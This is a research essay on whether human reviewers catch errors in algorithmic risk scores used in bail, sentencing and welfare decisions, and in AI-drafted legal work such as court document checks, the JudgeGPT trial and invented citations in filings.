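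GPT-5's consistency in tests doesn't show that it would resist briefs tailored to persuade it. When Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and directly prompted it to consider sympathy, it still followed the law every time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose work *Silicon Formalism* summarizes, found older models less consistent. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to pick the winner of hypothetical disputes, and some models gave inconsistent answers to the identical question in up to half the cases. GPT-5 is more stable, but the briefs it was tested on were written for human judges. In real litigation, a lawyer who knows which model the court uses could run it privately and rewrite a brief until it wins, which no one can do with a human judge.

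## Whether reviewers catch errors in risk scores and automated flags

Judges who see a risk score often depart from its recommendation. They did so in about a quarter of cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in 18% of cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The departures in Dane County spared some people cash bail that they didn't need. In the mid-Atlantic city, the people judges chose to release missed more hearings and had more new arrests than the people an algorithm would have chosen. The two courts used different tools, and the researchers counted errors differently. Both groups of researchers also had to work around not knowing what many defendants would have done under a different decision.

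### Why a court can't simply count the errors

The selective labels problem makes it hard to measure a risk score's errors, and even harder to measure a reviewer's. Suppose a man's risk score supports releasing him, but the judge jails him because she expects him to commit a crime. If she is right, she has caught an error in the score. But the crime doesn't happen because he is in jail, so the court's records look the same as if she had jailed someone harmless.

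When a judge releases someone whom the score would have detained, the court finds out whether that person comes back. It can therefore tell good overrides from bad ones only when the judge was more lenient than the score, so it can't calculate a full catch rate or false override rate from its own files.

Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score may understate their danger if judges detain people because of facts missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. Making no assumption is safer but supports almost no conclusions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) first assumed that none of the detained defendants would have offended, and then that all of them would have. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

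Researchers have two better methods. They can choose at random which cases come with a score and compare those cases with the rest. Or they can study a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges there release people whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can see how such people behave when released.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the first method to test the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Judges received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them in even-numbered cases, and decided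 the others without it.

The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which requires no upfront payment, and cash bail, which people must deposit before release. A local formula turned the PSA scores into a recommendation of one or the other. The 2025 article covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, and its authors describe the results as an illustration of their statistical method rather than the trial's final analysis.

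In an earlier version of the article, Ben-Michael and colleagues report counts of the judge's decisions. Staff calculated a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it, so the counts show how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation when the judge had not seen it.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise, score withheld | Judge decided otherwise, score shown |
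|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

Agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5% when the judge saw the score. This increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

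#### Whether the score made decisions more accurate

In this trial an error is either a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, or cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court's records show only the first kind of error. Random assignment still allows the groups to be compared on the second kind, because each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, he must be demanding cash from fewer of them.

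The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data can be used to work this through:

| | Score withheld | Score shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 of 943 (22.38%) | 202 of 948 (21.31%) | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 494 of 943 (52.39%) | 503 of 948 (53.06%) | +0.67 |
| Needless cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −0.67 |
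| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −1.74 |

The judge's error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower when he saw the score, although the rate itself can't be determined for either group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the simple 95% confidence interval for these counts runs from about 9 points fewer errors to about 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used the updated data and a more efficient method, also found no statistically significant change overall or among white, non-white, male or female arrestees. The judge also did not get noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

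Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, meaning large enough to detect an effect that matters. That seems generous for accuracy. Agreement rose by only 5.6 points, so the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points if the printout only moved decisions towards the recommendation and every such change corrected an error. The simple interval extends further than that on either side of its estimate, so the interim data could easily have missed a real improvement. The data are better evidence that the printout didn't change decisions greatly than that it had no effect on accuracy.

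#### The score without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had always followed the score's recommendations. No group in the trial was treated this way, but the missing outcomes are a problem only when the score recommends a signature bond and the judge demands cash, which happens in about 8% of cases. When the judge and the score agree, following the score changes nothing. When the score recommends cash bail and the judge grants a signature bond, the court sees what the person does. For the remaining 8%, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results.

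Following the score would have produced substantially more needless cash bail. The score recommended cash in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. The score's recommendations and the judge's decisions didn't differ significantly in how often they assigned signature bonds to people who were arrested again.

The article's abstract says that replacing the judge with the score gives worse performance, a stronger claim than the detailed results for new arrests support. Those results favour the judge only if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio they favour neither, and they do not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. If the two errors are equally bad, the overall comparison is undecided, though the score alone made significantly more errors in total for non-white arrestees.

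The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and had it choose between the two kinds of bond. Its choices would also have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's. This is weak evidence about current models, and no evidence about what a model could do with the police report and the lawyers' arguments, which Llama 3 wasn't given.

Showing judges the recommendation only in some cases didn't help much either. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show it only when both numbered scores were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. Compared with never showing it, this would have lowered the error rate by one percentage point.

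#### One commissioner made most of the decisions

The trial mostly tested one person, although the article refers to "judges". Court commissioners hold first hearings in Dane County, and *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Commissioner Jason Hanson held "the overwhelming majority" of them. More cases improve the estimate of how Hanson responds to a score, but they can't show how other judges would respond.

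Hanson thought the tool improved his decisions and called it the best he had. The researchers asked what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new arrests or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," he answered. Courts that ask reviewers whether a tool helps them should remember that reviewers can be confident in a tool that has no effect.

He also said in his interview that with experience he had become better at partly guessing the scores that staff withheld, although he couldn't be sure of his guesses. If he was right, the score also influenced some of the cases without a printout, which would make the score's effect look smaller. He paid less attention to the recommendation than to the score for missing court because he doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence, so the experiment measured his agreement with the part of the printout he trusted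 less.

Another problem is that the 2025 article reports accuracy in predicting new arrests, which is a poor match for the bail decision. Wisconsin law allows cash bail only in the amount needed to make sure that the defendant returns to court, and in practice the commissioner's choice between cash and a signature bond depended mainly on the risk that the defendant would not return. The mismatch doesn't matter much for the main result, because the 2024 version also tested missed hearings and found no significant improvement on that outcome.

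A score might also change decisions without making them more accurate if it mostly settles close calls, where either decision is about equally likely to be wrong. A hearing described by PBS Wisconsin suggests this possibility. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a second chance. Asmus, the presiding official, said it was "a close call" and followed the PSA, which meant a signature bond.

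#### The full trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) summarized the county's results from the whole trial. The score again changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the printout and 58% when he didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

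The printout made no significant difference to new criminal activity, which followed in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues give two likely explanations, though they aren't certain of either. The first is that the PSA was bad at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision but not another, so even a perfect score could have helped prevent few crimes.

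The second explanation accounts for the unchanged crime rate but not for the unchanged accuracy. A commissioner could become better at predicting who will be arrested even if his orders didn't affect who was arrested. If accuracy really didn't improve, the score's weakness is the more likely reason.

### The mid-Atlantic override study

Angelova and colleagues used the second method, which compares judges who differ in leniency. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool, which was built and tested on local defendants, recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

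The comparison holds the number of releases constant, so a judge can't improve her result simply by jailing more people. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If she overrides it only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, she will release the same 80, and the results will be identical. If she ranks people differently, her 80 will behave better than the algorithm's 80 only if she is better at telling who is risky.

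The algorithm's 80 will include some people she jailed, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers could estimate how the whole group would behave by using other judges' decisions, because the court's shifts assign cases almost at random and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone below that score.

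On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. Missed hearings or new arrests were 2.4 percentage points more common among the people they released. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Whether the result shows poor prediction depends on what the judges were trying to do. A judge who accepts some extra missed hearings to keep parents with their children isn't necessarily bad at predicting. In this city, however, the law required judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. Some judges may have pursued other aims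 anyway. If so, they still did worse at the task the law gave them, but poor prediction might not be the whole reason.

#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges seemed to differ from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also resembled the other judges in political affiliation, demographics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

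The pretrial report contained several such facts, including the defendant's address, a description of the charges and any warning from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict more. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk people, but no more accurate.

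In a survey, the weaker judges said they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. These answers are only suggestive, but they fit the court data and make it plausible that training on particular facts could help more than a general instruction to use discretion.

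A court would struggle to act on the 90% figure by letting only the best judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat it, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify which ones, since a judge with a few hundred cases can look good or bad by luck.

The 90% figure is also specific to this tool and this measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis by Rambachan (2024) of bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used to simulate large gains from an algorithm. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That is a minimum for one kind of mistake, so it doesn't contradict the 90%, but neither number is the share of bad judges.

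### How both results can hold

The two studies' findings could both be true in the same courthouse because they make different comparisons. Dane County's main finding is that a judge was about as accurate with the score as without it. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues found that judges with the score were less accurate than the score alone. They had no group of judges working without the tool, so they can't say whether those judges would have done even worse unaided.

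The studies disagree about whether the judge or the score does better alone, and much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers treated severity. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's recommendations as written, which called for cash bail far more often than the commissioner did. A harsher rule will produce more needless bail even if it ranks people's risk well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. If Dane County had made its formula more lenient, the score might have matched the commissioner.

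The right comparison depends on how a county will use the formula. A county that plans to follow it as written needs to know its effects, including how many people will go to jail because they lack cash. If the county can still change the cut-off, it can set the severity itself, so it needs to know which ranks people better.

The tools also differed in quality, and a judge loses less by ignoring a weak score. The mid-Atlantic city had built its score from local data, and the score predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The PSA is meant to work anywhere in the United States, and in Dane County it didn't separate people well by risk.

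The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, who might tell him about the defendant's job or family. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes, enough time for a question. Mid-Atlantic judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A reviewer who relies on much the same information the algorithm uses has few chances to learn something the score leaves out.

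Finally, one commissioner, Hanson, decided most of the Dane County cases. Since 10% of the mid-Atlantic judges beat their algorithm, Hanson may also have been better than most at judging these cases.

### Virginia, Pennsylvania and Michigan

Sentencing is harder to study than bail because a judge may depart from a risk score to punish the crime, and that departure can be mistaken for an error. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem.

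Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends some low-risk people for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from its recommendations. These departures were related to the defendant's age, marital status and job, which were associated with more lenient sentences, and to race, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. The racial pattern suggests that some judges used their discretion in a biased way, though it doesn't prove that race was the reason in any given case.

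Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to divert people. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate of reoffending is tentative because it relies on the shortcut described earlier, which assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Whether the judges' departures were errors also depends on how much extra crime one would accept for less imprisonment. Virginia's legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, which suggests that it would have accepted some extra crime.

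The best result for human reviewers comes from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report about a child. For a time the system displayed some faulty scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The faulty scores tested reviewers much as deliberately planted errors would. They also avoid much of the difficulty of studying courts, because researchers can check a score by recalculating it instead of waiting for an outcome.

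The screeners, though, caught scores that the system had miscalculated, which is different from catching a correctly calculated score that turns out to be wrong about a family. Staff who have heard the call and can look up the family's history may notice when a score doesn't fit what they know. The mid-Atlantic judges had the harder job of improving on a score that was working as designed.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud, and in many cases it accused claimants without anyone having examined the file. The state later reversed most of the fully automated findings and a large share of those in which staff had taken part. Findings with staff involvement had fewer errors, but the difference doesn't measure what share of errors staff caught. The agency hadn't assigned cases to staff at random, so the files they handled may have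 been stronger or weaker to begin with. Still, the reversals show that staff involvement did not protect many of the people accused.

### Laboratory studies

In a laboratory, researchers can choose cases whose outcomes they know, which removes the selective labels problem. They can also show the same case with and without a score. But they usually have to use members of the public instead of judges, and short written descriptions instead of hearings.

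Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize two such experiments on risk-score advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so departing from its advice made their predictions less accurate overall. The advice also affected high-risk Black and white defendants differently, even though it reduced false positives for both groups.

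Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. This low rate doesn't necessarily mean they resisted the advice, since it includes cases where they already agreed with the algorithm. If they disagreed with it in, say, 30% of cases, a 7% rate of change would mean they gave way in nearly a quarter of their disagreements.

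How well people predict without advice depends on the experiment. In one by Dressel and Farid (2018), members of the public did about as well as the commercial risk score COMPAS. But they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which no judge does. In later studies without this feedback, people did considerably worse. Laboratory participants also receive a list of relevant facts, while a judge has to find them among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. An experiment can therefore overstate how well human reviewers perform by removing distractions, or understate it by removing the additional facts that the best mid-Atlantic judges used.

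In both the laboratory and the mid-Atlantic study, people who were free to depart from a reasonably good score tended to be less accurate than the score itself. Dane County, the exception, had a weaker score, a harsher formula and a reviewer who heard from both sides.

### Whether judges rely on the tools too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and judges don't appear to use risk scores as a mental shortcut. They cite high override rates, the lack of any effect on outcomes in Dane County, and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that Virginia's tool lost influence over time. They think this should calm fears of automation bias, but they also want more studies that follow judges over several years.

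They are right that these judges don't simply approve what the tool recommends, since the judges reject half of its recommendations to detain people. The wider evidence also points to small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with modest reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so even these reductions may not be real.

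But an override rate, like an agreement rate, can't rule out automation bias. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. A judge who overrides 30 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones has an override rate of 30% and a catch rate of zero. In court, the selective labels problem would hide many of the tool's errors.

There are some signs that the recommendation itself influences judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 points at the cutoff where the recommendation switched from release to detain. Defendants just above and just below that cutoff should be about equally risky, so the sudden drop suggests that judges were responding to the recommendation as well as to the defendant. This reliance isn't necessarily excessive, because the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm would have had better results if they had followed it more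 often.

Dane County's results are also compatible with some automation bias. The commissioner followed the recommendations more often when he saw them, apparently without becoming more accurate. If his accuracy stayed the same, the printout must have caused about as many mistakes as it prevented. Some of the mistakes it caused would have come from following wrong recommendations, but the interim data are too noisy to show how many.

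The bail evidence gives courts more reason to worry about badly chosen overrides than about blind acceptance. This may not be true for other reviewers, such as a benefits clerk who sees the word "fraud" on a screen and has a long queue of files waiting. Bail judges are used to making these decisions themselves, and in both cities they could freely reject a recommendation.

Bail judges may not stay alert to errors either, because a reliable tool can make its reviewers complacent. Current risk scores are wrong often enough to give judges who see them every day reason to stay sceptical. A court that adopts a much better score could see fewer bad overrides, but after a year or two its judges might stop looking for the errors that remain.

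## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI-written text and document checks

Someone reviewing a document check or an AI-drafted brief can usually look up the right answer in the case file or a published ruling, whereas a judge reviewing a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will return to court. This should make errors easier to catch, but few studies have measured whether reviewers catch them. The most informative one concerns the debt cases in Los Angeles.

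### What the Los Angeles court missed without the tool

Worledge and colleagues first audited 188 debt cases that had ended in default judgments. In 4%, they found a defect that should have barred the judgment, such as a suit filed too late or missing evidence of who had owned the debt. In 10%, the creditor had requested more than the complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, they found technical errors that the creditor could probably have fixed by amending the complaint.

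The 4% comes from seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. With up to 30,000 requests a year, even a 2% rate would leave up to 600 people a year owing money under judgments the court should have refused.

In one random sample of 92 requests, six had a disqualifying defect and the court rejected none of them. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the true share of defective requests the court rejects might still be as high as 40%. But the result is unsurprising, because the average file is about 55 pages long and staff spend around four minutes on it. Usually no opponent points out what they missed either, because only 6% of people sued for debt in that court respond.

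### How the Default Assistant reaches a recommendation

The Default Assistant, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, breaks each legal requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. If any answer is no, the requirement fails.

To answer a question, the program converts the file into searchable text and retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant. The language model copies out the quotations and tables it needs. Ordinary software then looks for each extract in the original file, replaces the model's copy with the file's text, and discards any extract it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the remaining extracts.

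This makes it hard for an invented quotation to reach the reviewer, but the model can still misread a genuine one, and the search can miss a page. A reviewer can check a "satisfied" finding by following the link to the line it cites. Checking a "not satisfied" finding may mean searching the whole 55-page file, because no quotation can prove that something is absent. Wrong "satisfied" findings are therefore easier to catch, which helps the person being sued because those are the mistakes that cost them money.

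Worledge and colleagues also swapped defendants' names for ones that people associate with different races and genders. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

### The experiment with 66 law students

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review files with or without the tool. Every student had 80 minutes of training and used the same checklist. On the average requirement, students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9% less time, about 37 seconds instead of 49.

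Converting the published accuracy, precision and recall figures back into counts shows where the improvement came from. Each group completed 204 reviews.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without tool | Caught with tool | Wrongly rejected without tool | Wrongly rejected with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
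| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| All requirements | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students with the tool made 76 fewer errors than students without it. They wrongly rejected 68 fewer requirements but caught only eight more defects, six of them on a single requirement. When a defect should have barred the judgment entirely, students caught it in 9 of 11 reviews with the tool and 8 of 11 without it. With so few defects, one student's lapse can noticeably change recall.

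The tool mostly corrected the students' tendency to reject filings too readily, a mistake the Los Angeles court seldom makes because its staff approve almost everything. Worledge and colleagues suggest that this difference limited the improvement they could observe, and that a court might see a larger gain in defects caught. That is plausible, but hurried staff might also approve whatever the tool approved.

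#### What the students added to the tool

According to Worledge and colleagues, the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. The students also followed some of its wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, though this affected only a few cases per requirement.

The tool alone was right nearly 93% of the time, and students using it were right about 94% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The tool made roughly 104 errors across 1,428 answers, and the students' final answers contained 91. If the students corrected more than half of the tool's errors, fewer than 52 were left, so the other 40 or so errors in their final answers must be correct recommendations that they changed to wrong ones.

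These reviewers would therefore stop reducing errors overall if the tool's error rate fell to around 6%, and its actual rate was about 7%. A slightly better tool could have made their review counterproductive, at least if all errors count equally. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the court could easily end up with such a tool. The students were already less accurate than the tool alone at checking whether the request matched the complaint, at 91% against 93%. Eighteen of their 19 errors on that check were wrongful rejections, which a court worried about debtors might tolerate.

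#### How far the results carry over to a court

The participants were new to debt cases, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds. Participants also had up to ten minutes per case instead of four. The study was a single four-hour session, which is too short for anyone to become complacent. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

No group received recommendations without quotations, so the experiment can't show whether the quotations helped reviewers catch mistakes. Recommendations of just "satisfied" or "not satisfied" might have produced the same gain, or much more over-reliance.

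The results for students without the tool may be more useful to a court with no money for software. With a checklist and ten minutes, these students caught 8 of 11 disqualifying defects, while the court had caught none of six. The comparison is rough because the students knew they were in a study and the two sets of cases differ. Still, it suggests that giving reviewers a checklist and more time could improve their detection of defects more than adding the tool would.

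### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest trial of a language model in courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models for the country's trial judges. It searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes and adds the ten best-matching passages to the model's prompt before the model writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Footnotes let the judge open each passage.

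The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and six lectures on using it, with warnings about invented citations. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. The chatbot lectures greatly increased use. Judges who received them sent about 212 more messages than the group without the chatbot, while those who received the chatbot and the general course sent about 25 more.

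Districts where more judges had received the chatbot and the specific training resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, about 20%, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. This result is less certain than the size of the trial suggests, because court records were available only by district and only for one year after the first judges were trained. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each would have had to resolve roughly 30% more cases, which is a lot to attribute to a chatbot they used about five times a week.

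Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a drop that is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Faster decisions did not appear to lead to more appeals. But litigants appeal only if they notice a problem and have the money to contest it, and it may be years before anyone knows how many of these decisions higher courts reverse.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and specific training, against 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as with each other. These comparisons covered clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning, so a ruling could do well on all of them and still cite a case that doesn't exist.

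The trial did not measure how many wrong answers JudgeGPT gave or how many of them the judges noticed, so it provides neither a catch rate nor a false override rate.

The chat logs do show that the specific training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving and summarizing text and less for open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify and invented citations are more likely. A judge who asks for a summary of a document can check it against the original, so this kind of training could reduce errors in rulings even if judges get no better at spotting them. It didn't eliminate risky requests, though. Across all users, about a fifth of messages were requests for something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much guidance.

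### Invented citations in filings and rulings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal data company Vaquill (2026) reported that it had grown to 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

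Large firms make these mistakes too. The News reported that a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI on deploying AI responsibly, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge in 2026 for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes. Charlotin's entries also include decision-makers. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where, according to the database, both the prosecutor and the judge used AI.

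ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* reports that federal judges Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew their summer 2025 orders after the litigants pointed out the errors. Wingate at first blamed "clerical errors" and declined to explain further. Both judges acknowledged the use of AI in October, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them.

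Both orders went onto the public docket before anyone had reviewed them, FedScoop reported, so neither is an example of a reviewer missing an error. Neals has since banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft rulings and introduced several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The parties were well placed to check for errors. Defendants can recognize a quotation they never said, and the losing side has a strong reason to look up every case cited in the ruling. A court can't count on these checks in a default judgment, where the losing side is absent.

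#### Why the counts can't give a catch rate

Charlotin's database doesn't provide enough information to calculate lawyers' catch rate, because it contains only the AI-invented citations that a filer let through and a court then noticed and wrote about. The calculation requires a count of every citation that AI invented for lawyers, including those they deleted before filing. Suppose AI tools invent 10,000 citations. If lawyers remove 9,000 and courts notice half of the rest, the catch rate is 90% and 500 citations come to light. If lawyers remove only 5,000 and courts notice a tenth of the rest, 500 citations still come to light, but the catch rate is 50%.

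The growth of the database is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may be checking less, more of them may be using AI, or opponents and judges may have become better at spotting fakes. Official records don't help much, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knew of such incidents anecdotally but did not systematically track them nationally.

Many of these filers also never properly reviewed their filings. Some lawyers have told judges that they lacked the time to check. These cases are evidence that filers often skip review, which is a reason to make it the default, but we can learn little from them about how many errors a lawyer who does check will find.

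### How often the tools are wrong

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT invents citations. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of those from GPT-3.5 didn't exist or had the wrong case name. The figure fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

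GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so these rates may not describe current models, but the experiment shows that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a reviewer has more to look up and is less likely to spot a fake from memory.

Legal research products usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that such products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies, Vaquill reports.

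In a newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked legal research tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states' unemployment insurance statutes contain certain provisions. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped develop, was right 83% of the time.

The two commercial tools made opposite mistakes. Westlaw found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its positive answers were wrong. Lexis found only 29%, though most of the provisions it listed were correct. A lawyer can catch Westlaw's errors by opening each cited statute and discarding those that don't fit, though this is tedious. Checking Lexis's list the same way would miss most of the states it left out, because they have no citations to open.

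The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to shorten the background they supplied. US Department of Labor attorneys had spent more than six months compiling the answer key, but STARA identified five states they had missed on a question about support for unemployed people starting businesses. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers didn't recheck the commercial tools' apparent errors in the same way. A reviewer who trusted the official list would have overridden some of STARA's correct answers.

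#### Errors that looking up the case won't reveal

Hicks sorts the mistakes in AI-written legal work by what it takes to catch them. A free lookup is enough to catch a case that doesn't exist. To find that a real case doesn't support the point, someone has to read it. Catching a case that a higher court has overturned requires a citator, a service that tracks later rulings. Noticing an unnecessary concession or the omission of a good argument requires a lawyer who knows the client's case. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made this last kind of mistake.

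Public defenders described the same difficulty in interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). One had asked Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools about legal issues such as the insanity defence and received reasonable-sounding answers that cited real cases but often misdescribed them. Some defenders thought misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some misstatements of what cases held that AI had actually written, and had AI systems look for the errors. The best system, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to obtain outside paid databases.

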